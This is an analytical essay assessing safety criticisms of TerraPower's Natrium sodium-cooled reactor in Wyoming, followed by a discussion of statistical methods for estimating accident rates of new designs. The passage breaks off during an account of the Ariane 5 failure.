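Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, called the plant "a true 'Cowboy Chernobyl'" in the group's *NRC’s Rushed Approval of Bill Gates’ Experimental Wyoming Nuclear Reactor* (December 2025). He chose the name because, he said, the reactor could undergo rapid surges in power and lacks "a real containment". He also warned that sodium can catch fire. He accused the NRC's staff of hurrying their review under political pressure and putting off serious safety questions until it might be too late to fix anything.

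The fire hazard has little to do with Chernobyl, but the other claims all have parallels there. Those claims also concern features that someone can check, unlike many comparisons with Chernobyl.

Neither TerraPower nor the NRC seems to have answered the comparison with Chernobyl directly, and the two statements below do not address the physics. In 2023 a former security official at the Department of Energy raised the risk of accidents at Kemmerer, and TerraPower replied that it had considered and addressed such risks as far as reasonably possible, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Former DOE Nuclear Security Official Says Wyoming Reactor Not Safe* (2023). When the NRC approved construction, its chairman, Ho Nieh, spoke of a "rigorous and independent safety review", the American Public Power Association reported.

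Two weeks before Lyman spoke, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had given a much fuller answer in its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application*, addressed to the agency's chairman. The committee is a standing panel of technical experts who review applications independently of the NRC's staff. It supported the permit but also listed what TerraPower still had to show, and several of those items overlap with Lyman's complaints.

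The NRC issued the construction permit on 9 March 2026, and TerraPower officially began construction in April. In September the lead contractor, Bechtel, left the project after the two companies failed to agree on terms. TerraPower had not named a replacement by mid-October, according to *Kemmerer Plans For 1,600 Nuclear Plant Workers In Limbo* (Meadows, 2026). The company still plans to have the plant in service in 2031, according to *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project* (Bleizeffer, 2026).

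The permit lets TerraPower build the plant but not run it. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* of 4 March 2026 notes that the decision "does not constitute approval of the design". TerraPower needs a separate operating licence and does not appear to have applied for one by early December 2026. Much of the comparison with Chernobyl therefore concerns features that engineers have not finished designing.

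### How Natrium works

The Natrium reactor would produce 840 megawatts of heat, about a quarter as much as Chernobyl's Unit 4, and roughly 345 megawatts of electricity. Its core sits in a pool of liquid sodium, which carries heat well. Because sodium boils at about 880°C, the reactor can run very hot at close to atmospheric pressure. An ordinary pressurized water reactor needs about 150 times that pressure to keep its water liquid.

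Sodium slows neutrons very little, so the chain reaction runs on fast neutrons. These split uranium-235 less readily than slow ones, so the fuel has to contain more of it, up to 20% compared with less than 5% in most power reactors. Natrium's fuel is also a metal, whereas most reactors use a ceramic oxide. Metal conducts heat better, so the fuel stays cooler and stores less energy.

Sodium reacts violently with water. In the steam generators of earlier sodium-cooled plants, only the walls of thin metal tubes separated the two. Natrium has a second sodium circuit that heats molten salt, which flows to a separate part of the site and boils water for the turbine. Large tanks can store the hot salt, so the plant can temporarily deliver up to 500 megawatts when demand is high.

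### What happens when a fast core loses sodium

Losing sodium can raise reactivity in a fast core, as losing water did at Chernobyl, but mainly for a different reason.

Boiling away the sodium raises reactivity in three ways. Neutrons lose a little speed each time they hit a sodium nucleus, so they stay faster without it. A faster neutron releases more new neutrons, on average, when the fuel absorbs it, especially if the fuel is plutonium. It can also split uranium-238, which slow neutrons almost never do. Finally, sodium absorbs a few neutrons, and losing it leaves those available for fission.

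But sodium also bounces escaping neutrons back into the core, so losing it lets more of them leak out, which lowers reactivity. Which effect is larger depends mostly on the size of the core. In a small core, every neutron is close to the edge, so losing sodium usually lowers reactivity overall. Few neutrons can escape from the middle of a large core, and losing sodium there can raise reactivity. For large plutonium-fuelled cores, physicists have calculated that losing all the sodium would add reactivity equal to several times the delayed-neutron share, about as large as the void effect at Chernobyl. Lyman's concern about power surges therefore has a basis in fast-reactor physics.

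How far Chernobyl applies to Natrium depends partly on the fuel. TerraPower will not add plutonium, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards accepts that this makes the void effect smaller than in other sodium-cooled designs, though it gives no figure in its letter. Some plutonium forms in any uranium fuel as a reactor runs, so the void effect has to be acceptable for old fuel as well as new, which the RBMK's designers failed to ensure.

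How the core could lose its sodium matters even more. At Chernobyl the water was already close to boiling. Sodium leaves the core of a fast reactor at roughly 500 to 550°C, more than 300 degrees below its boiling point. Natrium's reactor vessel has no openings below the surface of the pool, and a second vessel surrounds it to catch leaks. Apart from stray gas bubbles, the core could lose sodium only after something else had badly overheated it. The void effect is therefore unlikely to start an accident, though it could make one much worse.

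Other effects push the power down as the core heats up. Besides the usual feedback from hotter fuel, the fuel rods grow longer, which spreads the fuel out. The steel plate under the core also expands and moves the fuel assemblies apart, so more neutrons escape between them. The committee called the combined result "net negative reactivity feedback" and a strong response to unexpected surges.

TerraPower's preliminary calculations covered two accidents in which the scram fails completely. In one, a control rod withdraws by mistake, and in the other, the main sodium pumps lose power. Some fuel rods could burst and release the gas inside them, but the feedback should prevent the fuel from melting and the sodium from boiling, a protection that an RBMK lacked at low power.

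The committee did not regard the matter as closed, and asked TerraPower to quantify its margin against a net positive coefficient. The feedback depends on how thousands of hot fuel rods bend while the structure around the core holds them in place, which is hard to calculate. A simple model, in which the power of the whole core rises and falls together, may not be good enough. The NRC's staff have reviewed the company's method for analysing whether the core's power is stable, but that review did not cover whether Natrium's core is stable. The net negative coefficient is so far a prediction about an unfinished design, though there are good physical reasons to expect it.

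A 1955 accident shows why the bending matters. Part of the core melted in Experimental Breeder Reactor I, a tiny fast reactor in Idaho, during a test with reduced cooling. As the fuel rods heated up, they bowed inwards, bringing the fuel closer together and raising the power. Engineers then built a core that held the rods firmly, and the instability went away. This accident is probably the right place to start for anyone worried about surges in a fast reactor, because fuel movement caused the surge and Natrium's designers have to rule out the same thing. An earthquake could also shift the fuel, and the committee singled out that question for the operating-licence review.

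### If the fuel melts

Lyman and TerraPower disagree most seriously about what would happen in a badly damaged core. Fuel in a water-moderated reactor needs the water around it to sustain the chain reaction, so a heap of melted fuel is usually less reactive than the original core. A fast reactor needs no moderator, so if melted fuel collected in one place, reactivity could rise sharply and the fuel could release a burst of energy.

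Designers of earlier sodium-cooled reactors considered this possibility in their plans and called it a "hypothetical core disruptive accident". TerraPower will not design for it, and intends to show in its application for an operating licence that such an accident is too unlikely to be credible. It argues that Natrium's safety features make melting extremely improbable, and that metal fuel, unlike oxide, is unlikely to add reactivity if it does melt. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards cites work by American national laboratories in support of the claim about metal fuel. The committee thinks TerraPower can reasonably expect to prove its case, and will examine the proof later.

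The sodium could still boil or the fuel could melt if the scram failed and several control rods withdrew at once, or both sodium pumps seized instead of slowing down gradually. TerraPower plans to install an interlock that stops more than one rod from withdrawing, and to design the pumps so that enough sodium can flow past a seized rotor. The preliminary design does not classify the interlock as safety equipment, but the company has agreed to review that classification.

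Soviet designers also dismissed a dangerous state because they believed it would never arise. TerraPower is in a much better position, because it has analyses of such states and outside reviewers who know about them. But its argument still depends on the accident being improbable. That claim needs more support than a claim that a surge is physically impossible, and Natrium has no operating record to provide it.

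### The tests of 3 April 1986

Supporters of sodium-cooled reactors have good evidence from the same month as Chernobyl. Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) was a small power plant in Idaho that produced 62.5 megawatts of heat and used metal fuel in a pool of sodium, as Natrium will. On 3 April 1986, engineers from Argonne National Laboratory ran two tests on it with the automatic scram disabled.

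In the morning, with the reactor at full power, the operators switched off the pumps that pushed sodium through the core. The pumps coasted to a stop, and the hottest sodium leaving the core reached about 700°C, some 200 degrees above normal. The heat made the core expand, more neutrons leaked out, and the chain reaction died away. Within about five minutes the power had fallen close to zero, and the sodium had cooled again. By then it was circulating on its own, because hot sodium rises and cool sodium sinks.

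That afternoon they brought the reactor back to full power and stopped the flow in the second sodium circuit, so it no longer carried away the core's heat. The pool warmed slowly, and the power again fell by itself. Neither test damaged the fuel.

Metal fuel helped because it runs only a little hotter than the sodium around it. When power drops, fuel cools and absorbs fewer neutrons, which pushes the power back up. Oxide fuel is so hot inside that it has a long way to cool, and this effect can keep the reactor running. Metal fuel cools much less, so the effect is smaller.

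In the Idaho tests, EBR-II shut itself down without an automatic scram. During the Chernobyl test 23 days later, the scram still worked, but using it probably destroyed the reactor. Judged only by whether the operators had disabled safety systems, the Idaho tests would look more dangerous.

Natrium would produce about 13 times as much heat as EBR-II, from a larger core. A larger share of neutrons escapes from a small core, which strengthens the feedback from expansion and keeps the void effect low. The tests therefore show that expansion can stop the chain reaction in a real power plant with this type of fuel and coolant, but not how strong the effect would be in Natrium. The sodium did not boil in either test, so the tests also provide no evidence about what a large core would do once boiling began.

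The pumps also slowed gradually, which gave the core time to expand while some sodium was still flowing. A pump that seized would not provide that time. A larger American reactor, the Fast Flux Test Facility in Washington State, withstood similar tests later in 1986. It could produce 400 megawatts of heat, but the tests started at no more than half power, and engineers had fitted its core with devices that let more neutrons escape when the pumps stopped.

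Today the tests are probably most useful for checking computer models. Engineers can trust a model more for a larger core if it reproduces the temperatures measured at EBR-II, but they still need to allow for error in its results. The committee similarly told TerraPower to establish its uncertainties and validate its models of natural circulation.

### Shutdown and cooling

Chernobyl's emergency shutdown was slow and could add reactivity at first. Natrium's control rods drop by gravity when either of two different trip systems cuts the current that holds them up. If the rods stick, motors drive them in. The rods are divided into two groups, each with a different rod shape, so a distorted core is less likely to jam them all. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, safe shutdown needs neither electrical power nor operator action. This is a real difference from Chernobyl,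 and engineers can test most of it before the reactor starts.

Fukushima is a more useful comparison than Chernobyl for the removal of heat after shutdown. Natrium has one cooling system that lets air flow around the outside of the reactor vessel at all times, and another that uses air to cool the second sodium circuit and can work with or without power. A blackout like the one that melted Fukushima's cores should therefore be much less dangerous at the Natrium plant in Wyoming.

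But both systems draw air through long passages, and the committee pointed out that an external event could block those passages. That would be a common-cause failure, like the flooding of switchgear at Fukushima. In a draft safety evaluation, the NRC's staff noted that TerraPower's combined risk assessment so far covers only events that begin inside the plant. They accepted this for a construction permit but wanted the assessment extended for the operating licence. Japan's preparations for severe accidents also covered only events that begin inside the plant, and the utilities never extended them.

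### Functional containment

Natrium will rely on what TerraPower calls functional containment instead of the thick, pressure-holding building that surrounds most Western reactors. Functional containment is a series of barriers that together are supposed to keep any release below the legal limits. The inner barriers, which count as safety equipment, enclose the core and the sodium around it, and the outer barriers serve as a backup. Compared with earlier sodium-cooled reactors, the barriers may leak more, and some of the outer ones do not count as safety equipment.

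The first argument for omitting a strong building designed to hold steam from Natrium's design is that the sodium is at atmospheric pressure. Unlike the water in an ordinary reactor, it would not flash into vapour if a pipe broke, so there would be little to push radioactive material out.

That reasoning fails if something else supplies the pressure, such as a burst of energy from melted fuel. A 2022 study for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which the committee cites, assumed that such an accident would force 350 kilograms of sodium into the containment. Lyman's two reasons for the name "Cowboy Chernobyl" are therefore one argument, which depends on whether TerraPower can rule out violent surges. If it can, weaker barriers may be enough, but if it cannot, both of his objections stand. A sodium fire could also heat the air and carry radioactive particles, and the committee regards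 containing such fires as a main purpose of containment in this type of reactor.

Lyman quotes the NRC staff's admission that they "did not come to a final determination" on whether functional containment is adequate. He says that adding a containment building after construction has started would be utterly impractical. By law the NRC can still refuse the operating licence, and the builder carries that risk. But Lyman is right about the incentives, since refusing to license a finished plant that cost about $10 billion would be much harder than requiring a design change before construction.

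Another argument for a strong building does not depend on any particular accident. TerraPower chose its barriers by analyzing a list of possible accidents, which cannot include those nobody has thought of. Downer made this point about risk estimates after Fukushima. A strong building gives some protection against unforeseen accidents, though not against all of them, and the steam explosion at Chernobyl might have broken a Western containment too.

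### The regulator

The NRC is a separate commission, whereas the Soviet regulator had for years been part of the ministry responsible for the RBMK. The NRC's advisers published their doubts about Natrium, and the NRC's transcript of their committee's November 2025 meeting lists Lyman as a public participant. His strongest quotation comes from the NRC staff's evaluation, and Chernobyl's operators had no comparable source.

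The NRC does face political pressure to work quickly, however. An executive order of May 2025 required it to finish such reviews within 18 months, and its staff completed this one nine months ahead of their original schedule. The NRC attributes the speed to a dedicated core team, extensive audits and shorter documents. The commissioners asked nine written questions, but they do not normally challenge the staff's technical findings.

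Lyman says the NRC's staff could have finished so fast only by dismissing problems or postponing them. They did postpone a good deal, but American law has long allowed this for construction permits. The staff explained in a draft of the evaluation that an applicant may describe parts of its design at a "functional or conceptual level". Postponed questions are therefore weak evidence that the deadline changed the result. Better evidence would be a finding that the staff altered, or a question they dropped, to finish on time, and Lyman's statement gives no example of either. The operating-licence review will be a harder test of the agency's independence, because by then a demand for changes could be very expensive.

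A newer NRC rule, from October 2026, may matter more for later reactors. It lets companies rely more easily on safety authorisations that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has already given to demonstration reactors. The Department of Energy also promotes and funds new reactors, including up to $2 billion for Natrium. The arrangement is still far from the Soviet one, because the NRC makes the final decision on commercial plants, but the rule gives more weight to the judgement of a department that wants the reactors built.

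### Fermi 1 and Monju

Two accidents at sodium-cooled reactors resemble what could go wrong at Kemmerer more closely than Chernobyl does. Neither of them harmed the public.

Fermi 1, near Detroit, was a fast reactor with metal fuel. In October 1966 a loose piece of zirconium blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core, and fuel melted in two assemblies. The piece came from a lining that the designers had added as a precaution against a meltdown. nuclear-news' *Sodium cooled nuclear reactors are not necessarily safer* (2026), a repost of an older article by a critic, says that staff had dismissed signs of poor cooling in June and again in August. The article mocks the Department of Energy's claim that such reactors allow a "long grace period" for correcting problems, which is useful only if staff act on the warning signs.

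The tests at EBR-II showed what happens when the whole core overheats, so they do not cover a local blockage like the one at Fermi 1. A blockage in a few assemblies hardly changes the temperature of the rest, so the core's expansion would not shut the reactor down. Protection has to come from fuel assemblies with several inlets, instruments that detect a local problem, and operators who trust those instruments. The melting at Fermi 1 did not spread through the core or cause an explosion, which is some evidence against the worst fears about melted metal fuel, but not strong evidence, because it involved only two assemblies.

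Monju was a Japanese demonstration reactor. In December 1995, a few months after it first generated power, the casing of a temperature sensor broke in the second sodium circuit. Several hundred kilograms of sodium leaked and burned. The sodium in that circuit was not radioactive. But the operator hid video of the damage, and the scandal helped keep the plant shut for more than 14 years. It ran again only briefly before the government decided to close it permanently.

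Every step of the leak could happen at Natrium, which also has a second circuit full of hot sodium. TerraPower plans to put two barriers between sodium and air in only some places. The advisory committee wants to know more about how a fire would spread and how the plant would fight it. The NRC's commissioners listed sodium fires among the main uncertainties, including fires that might start when workers move used fuel from sodium into water.

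An article published by CNDP India, an anti-nuclear coalition, cites Monju in arguing that Wyoming will probably be left with "a nuclear lemon". Monju's history supports that prediction better than it supports one of mass contamination. A small fire with no radioactive release ruined an expensive plant, partly because the operator lied about it. Whether TerraPower would be more honest does not depend on its choice of coolant.

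There is no obvious past accident to study for Natrium's heat exchangers, where sodium heats molten salt. They replace the steam generators of older plants, which nearly eliminates the danger of sodium meeting water. But if a tube leaks, sodium could react with the salt. The commissioners called this one of the greatest uncertainties about the plant's hazards, and TerraPower has not yet finished the research that would settle it. A proposed permit condition would require the company to report on that research every year.

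## Estimating a new design's accident rate from past accidents and past successes

TerraPower argues that a violent accident in Natrium's core is too unlikely to design for, but the reactor has no operating record to support this. An accident rate for a new design has to come from the designers' calculations or from the record of older reactors, and these two estimates can differ by a factor of about 300.

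### Accidents divided by reactor-years

The simplest estimate divides the number of accidents by the time that reactors have spent operating. In January 2026 the IAEA counted 20,551 reactor-years worldwide. With three accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima), the rate is about 1.5 per 10,000 reactor-years. Fukushima destroyed three cores, so counting damaged cores instead of accidents gives a total of five and a rate of 2.4 per 10,000 reactor-years. At these rates, the 415 reactors now operating would have an accident about every 16 years, or a damaged core about every 10.

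A single tsunami destroyed three reactor cores at Fukushima, which can reasonably be counted as one accident or as three. Someone estimating how often to expect a nuclear disaster should count one, while someone insuring individual reactors should count three.

Three accidents are very few to base a rate on. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 4.3 in 10,000.

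A broader definition gives more accidents. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, used a list of ten partial or complete core melts since 1959, including Fermi 1 and counting Fukushima once. The world had accumulated about 14,500 reactor-years by then, which gives one melt per 1,450 reactor-years, or about 7 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Two of the ten melts were at small experimental reactors in California and Idaho that are not in the IAEA's list of power reactors, so the estimate includes their accidents but not their operating time. The error is small because they did not run for long, but the same mistake could be serious in a smaller sample.

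The estimate also depends on which reactors are in the sample. Chernobyl's power surge depended on a void coefficient that water-moderated reactors do not have, so there is a good case for leaving it out when estimating their rate. But then the operating years of the other RBMKs must be left out too. The 17 RBMKs have run for roughly 570 reactor-years, counting from each unit's connection to the grid until it closed or until the start of 2026. Without the RBMKs, there are two accidents in just under 20,000 reactor-years, or 1.0 per 10,000. The RBMKs alone have one accident in 570 reactor-years, or about 18 per 10,000, although most of those years came after the Soviet Union had modified the design.

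After excluding Chernobyl, someone could also exclude Three Mile Island because operators are now better trained, and Fukushima because most plants are not exposed to tsunamis. That would leave no accidents, which is the pattern Downer criticized. A physical argument supports excluding Chernobyl, and excluding the other two would need equally good arguments.

Even a sound accident rate is easy to misuse. Two months after Fukushima, a French engineer and an economist divided the number of destroyed reactors, four, by 14,000 reactor-years, then multiplied the result by 30 years and the number of reactors. They put the risk of an accident at nearly 50% for France and more than 100% for the European Union. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque point out that no probability can exceed 100%. The results, 0.49 and 1.22, are expected numbers of accidents. The chances of at least one accident are about 39% and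 70%, if Soviet and Japanese accidents give the right rate for France.

### What published studies found

To find out how much Fukushima should change the estimate, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque fitted four statistical models to the ten core melts and calculated the rate with and without the 2011 accident. The rates below are per 10,000 reactor-years.

| What the model assumes | Rate in 2010 | Rate in 2011 |
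|---|---|---|
| The rate never changes | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| The rate never changes, and an earlier risk study counts as evidence | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| The rate changes steadily over time | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Recent years count for more than distant ones | 0.44 | 19.5 |

Assuming a constant accident rate means that one more accident changes the estimate little, but it also treats a reactor from 1960 as equivalent to one from 2010. Most of the core melts happened early, when there were few reactors, so the estimated rate falls by about 11% a year in a model that allows for a trend. That model's estimate for 2010 is about a sixtieth of the constant-rate estimate, although both use the same nine accidents before Fukushima.

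The last model multiplies all earlier accidents and operating years by 0.814 each year, so an accident in the latest year has a large effect on the estimate. The paper's results table shows a more than 40-fold rise, but its abstract gives a tenfold rise. Applying the paper's formulas to a constant fleet of 433 reactors also gives about a 40-fold rise, so the table is probably closer to correct.

Because core melts are rare, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) also counted much smaller accidents in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*. They collected 174 accidents since 1946 and estimated the cost of each, including $6 million for every death. For accidents costing at least $20 million, they found a current rate of 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year, or about one a year worldwide. The rate fell until Chernobyl, with no statistically significant fall afterwards. The median cost also fell, from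 $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the worst accidents became far more extreme. Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of the total cost of all 174 accidents.

From this they calculated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. Their later article, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, used 216 events and lengthened the period to 60 to 150 years. Forecasts like these extrapolate from many small accidents to a few enormous ones, which may have different causes. The database also includes accidents in mines, in fuel factories and during transport, although the researchers divided the number of accidents by the number of reactors.

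Ha-Duong and Journé built their own list of nuclear accidents for *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) because no authoritative public record exists. They found a 14% chance that a random five-year period would include an accident at level 7, the top of the international scale, and a 67% chance that it would include one at level 4 or above. If the risk is the same every year, that averages to one level 7 accident about every 33 years and one at level 4 or above every four or five years.

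Researchers disagree about how much the industry has learned. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2016) estimates one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years, with a 95% interval of 1,442 to 13,548. It finds little or no learning effect, depending on whether the accident list comes from a newspaper or from Sovacool. These results do not directly contradict the falling trend in core melts, because a plant can become less likely to melt without having fewer minor accidents. But they make it hard to assume that experience steadily lowers every kind of risk.

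### The designers' figures

Designers use probabilistic safety analysis to calculate the core damage frequency without waiting for accidents. They list events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and work out which further failures would then damage the core. They estimate the probability of each combination and add up the probabilities.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque collected several American estimates of the core melt rate. A pioneering 1975 study gave 5 per 100,000 reactor-years, and a 1990 study of five plants averaged about 9. In 2008 an industry research institute estimated 2. Companies give much lower figures for newer designs. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, published by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, cites Westinghouse's estimate of about one core melt in two million reactor-years for the AP1000, the type recently built at Vogtle.

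Bizet and Lévêque (2016) point out in *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents* that, for a fleet of 400 reactors, a rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year means a major accident every 25 years. A rate of 1 in a million means one every 2,500 years.

The record can rule out some of these figures for some groups of reactors. If every reactor in history had had a rate of 2 in 100,000, we would expect 0.4 accidents so far, and the chance of three or more would be less than 1%. That rate is therefore much too low for the world's reactors as a whole. But the institute calculated it for American plants in the 2000s. *Reassessing Double-Ended Guillotine Break Requirements* (Weaver, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives the United States 4,880 reactor-years of experience by the end of 2023. One of the three accidents happened there. At a constant rate of 2 in 100,000,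 the chance of at least one accident over that period would have been 9%, so the American record neither refutes nor confirms the figure.

According to Wheatley and colleagues, specialists in these analyses respond that the gap exists only for people who ignore what the analyses leave out. Many of the analyses cover only normal operation and faults that begin inside the plant. This is a fair defence of the method, but it also means the published figure is not an estimate of the total risk. An analysis of Fukushima Daiichi that left out floods could have been entirely correct about the risks it covered and still have given the plant's owner no warning of the 2011 accident.

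The industry also argues that it fixes faults after each accident, so the old rate no longer applies. Jukka Laaksonen, a vice president of the Russian company Rusatom Overseas, gives the example of the 1955 meltdown at Experimental Breeder Reactor I, which led to a design rule that reactivity must fall as power rises. But the RBMK reactor at Chernobyl still did not meet that rule at low power in 1986. Many plants did change after Three Mile Island and Fukushima, and at least some of those changes probably helped, but the studies above disagree about how much.

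### Giving old evidence less weight

It may seem natural to compromise by counting the old reactors, but for less. Statisticians have a standard way of doing this, called the power prior. It multiplies past accidents and past operating time by the same weight, w, between 0 (ignore the old reactors) and 1 (treat them as if they were the new design). In the simplest version:

expected rate = (a + w·y₀ + y) / (b + w·t₀ + t)

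Here y₀ is the number of accidents at the old reactors in t₀ reactor-years, and y is the number at the new design in t reactor-years. The terms a and b express our other beliefs about the rate as if we had seen a accidents in b reactor-years. When a and b are close to zero, this prior is weak and the result depends almost entirely on the data.

Suppose a new design has not yet run, so y and t are both zero, and the old record is three accidents in 20,551 reactor-years. With a very weak prior, the results per 10,000 reactor-years are:

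| Weight on the old record | Expected rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.3 to 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.1 to 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | almost 0 to 9.2 |

Giving less weight to the old reactors' record does not change the expected accident rate, because the same weight applies to their accidents and their years of operation, and it cancels out. A designer who says "those reactors were different, so their accidents don't count against us" also gives up the evidence from 20,000 reactor-years of mostly safe operation. That designer should be less certain about how high or low the new design's rate could be, and the top of the range rises as the weight falls.

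If we use Westinghouse's estimate as a strong prior, entered as one accident in two million reactor-years, and give the old record a weight of 0.1, the expected rate drops to about 0.6 per million reactor-years. But nearly all of that drop comes from Westinghouse's calculation. Giving the old record less weight only makes the calculation count for more, so the result is no better supported than the calculation.

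Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's model with a yearly discount gives older years less weight than recent ones. It gave a low rate for 2010 because the recent years had no core melts. The low rate came from that record of improvement, so it is not a counterexample, though it may look like one.

To justify a lower expected rate for a particular design, one needs a reason to think that it removes a cause of accidents and does not replace it with another:

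new rate = old rate − rate from causes removed + rate from causes added

Water-moderated reactors lack the positive void coefficient that contributed to Chernobyl, so excluding that accident from the three lowers their estimate from 1.5 to 1.0 in 10,000. There could be a good case for excluding more accidents for Natrium, because its air cooling should work without the pumps and power supplies that failed at Fukushima. But Natrium adds other possible causes of accidents: sodium fires, melted fuel becoming more reactive, and heat exchangers with no operating history. The record of water-cooled reactors contains almost no evidence about these causes. Designers tend to have better evidence about the causes they have removed than about those they have added, because they designed the reactor with the past accidents in mind.

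### What a clean record can support

Dividing accidents by reactor-years gives a new design with no accidents a rate of zero, which is too low. The record can still be used to estimate how high the true rate could plausibly be. If the rate is λ per reactor-year, the chance of no accidents in t reactor-years is e^(−λt). Setting this chance to 5% gives λ ≈ 3/t, the 95% upper bound on the rate.

A design that has run for 300 reactor-years without an accident could therefore still have a rate of 1 in 100. To support a claim of 1 in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 accident-free reactor-years. The world's present fleet would take more than 700 years to accumulate that many.

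If all three major accidents were explained away, the formula would give an upper bound of 1.5 in 10,000 per reactor-year, based on zero accidents in 20,551 reactor-years. This equals the original estimate based on three accidents. The expected rate would be lower, but the record would still be consistent with that original rate.

US regulations require nuclear plants to survive a sudden, complete break of the largest pipe in the reactor's cooling circuit. Weaver and colleagues, mostly at Idaho National Laboratory, recommend that the NRC stop using this break as a basis for design. They found no such break in more than 20,000 reactor-years, and they call operating experience the most compelling evidence. But that record alone supports only an upper limit of about 1.5 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and they say the true rate is far below 1 in 100,000.

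The rest of the argument comes from studies of how pipes fail. The steel is ductile, so a crack should grow slowly and leak long before the pipe breaks, which gives inspectors time to find it. This mechanism is a better reason to believe the low rate than the clean record is, because it explains why a pipe should not break suddenly. It also shows what could undermine the claim. Weaver and colleagues acknowledge uncertainty about the long-term effects of ageing and the combined effects of several kinds of damage. A record that comes mostly from younger pipes is weaker evidence about those effects.

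Again, the count depends on a definition. In 1986 an 18-inch pipe ruptured at the Surry plant in Virginia and killed four workers. Corrosion had thinned its wall from half an inch to as little as a twentieth of an inch. The pipe carried feedwater and was not part of the reactor's cooling circuit, so it does not count as the kind of break the rule covers. Excluding it is justified if the two sets of pipes wear differently, but belonging to another system is not a good enough reason by itself.

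Certifying aircraft in stages is a practical way around the shortage of evidence. A new type might make only about 1,000 test flights before certification, far too few to support a claim about the tens of millions of flights that a successful type will make. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests first certifying only a small fleet for a limited period, for example six months. If nothing goes wrong, those flights become evidence for certifying a larger fleet for the next six months. The method still requires some initial confidence that the software has no faults. It helps less with reactors, because they accumulate operating experience much more slowly and a single early failure can be very harmful.

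### When the new system is probably better

Engineers often have no record for a new system but do have one for the system it replaces, and good reasons to think that the replacement is better. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) showed that treating the new system as only as reliable as the old, which seems cautious, can be too optimistic even if the new system is certain to be better.

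As an invented example, suppose an old shutdown system fails either once in 10 demands or once in 10,000, and we think the two rates are equally likely. Its replacement is certain to be no worse. It fails once in 1,000 demands if the old system fails once in 10, and once in 10,000 if the old system does too. The replacement then passes 100 tests.

The improvement made the new system better, but it also removed the kind of fault that testing would have found. The bad version of the new system fails once in 1,000 demands, so it will pass 100 tests about nine times out of ten, and the tests can hardly distinguish it from the good version. The correct expected failure rate is about 5 in 10,000. An assessor who uses the old system's odds would estimate about 1 in 10,000, on the reasoning that the bad version would almost certainly have failed a test by now.

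The reason for thinking the new system is better also matters. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) compares several. If engineers keep an old system and add an independent monitor that can also shut the machine down, there is strong evidence of improvement, because the new system should fail only in situations where the old one would have failed too. If a better team builds a replacement from scratch with better methods, the new system will probably be better, but a good process could still produce an unusually poor system. Removing known bugs usually helps, but a repair sometimes introduces a new bug. The amount of doubt to keep can be judged from how often such repairs have made things worse in the past.

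The same approach can handle a change in surroundings. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an unchanged self-driving car that has driven safely in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. An assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, because difficult situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. The goal is to show that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 situations.

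In the example, 1,000 winter situations without a failure count as much as about 120 in summer. With 200 summer situations already completed, the winter evidence raises confidence that the goal is met from 84% to 90%. More winter driving adds almost nothing after that, because the remaining doubt is mostly about whether winter results apply to summer. With a power prior, enough old evidence eventually outweighs all other evidence, even at a low weight. Limiting how much old evidence can add seems more realistic when the main worry is that the new conditions contain something the old ones did not.

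### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up on its first flight, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The cause was in its inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's design, particularly its software, was practically the same as on the older Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to a calculation that Ariane 5 did not need. Before launch, the software works out which way is down and which way is north. On Ariane 4, this calculation kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that the crew could quickly restart the countdown if it stopped in the last few seconds. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence that made the feature unnecessary, but the engineers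 kept it for "commonality reasons". The Board presumed they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

One number in the calculation depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. The software converted it from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number could not reach that limit during the first 40 seconds. Ariane 5 accelerated harder and followed a different path, and its horizontal speed built up five times as fast. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the number became too large to convert.

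The software treated this as an equipment fault and shut its computer down, as its specification required. The backup unit had shut down a fraction of a second earlier because it was running the same software on the same data. The main computer then read a diagnostic message from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned sharply into the airflow and began to break apart, which triggered its self-destruct system.

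The engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against flight-path data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the system's specification, so the tests did not include it.

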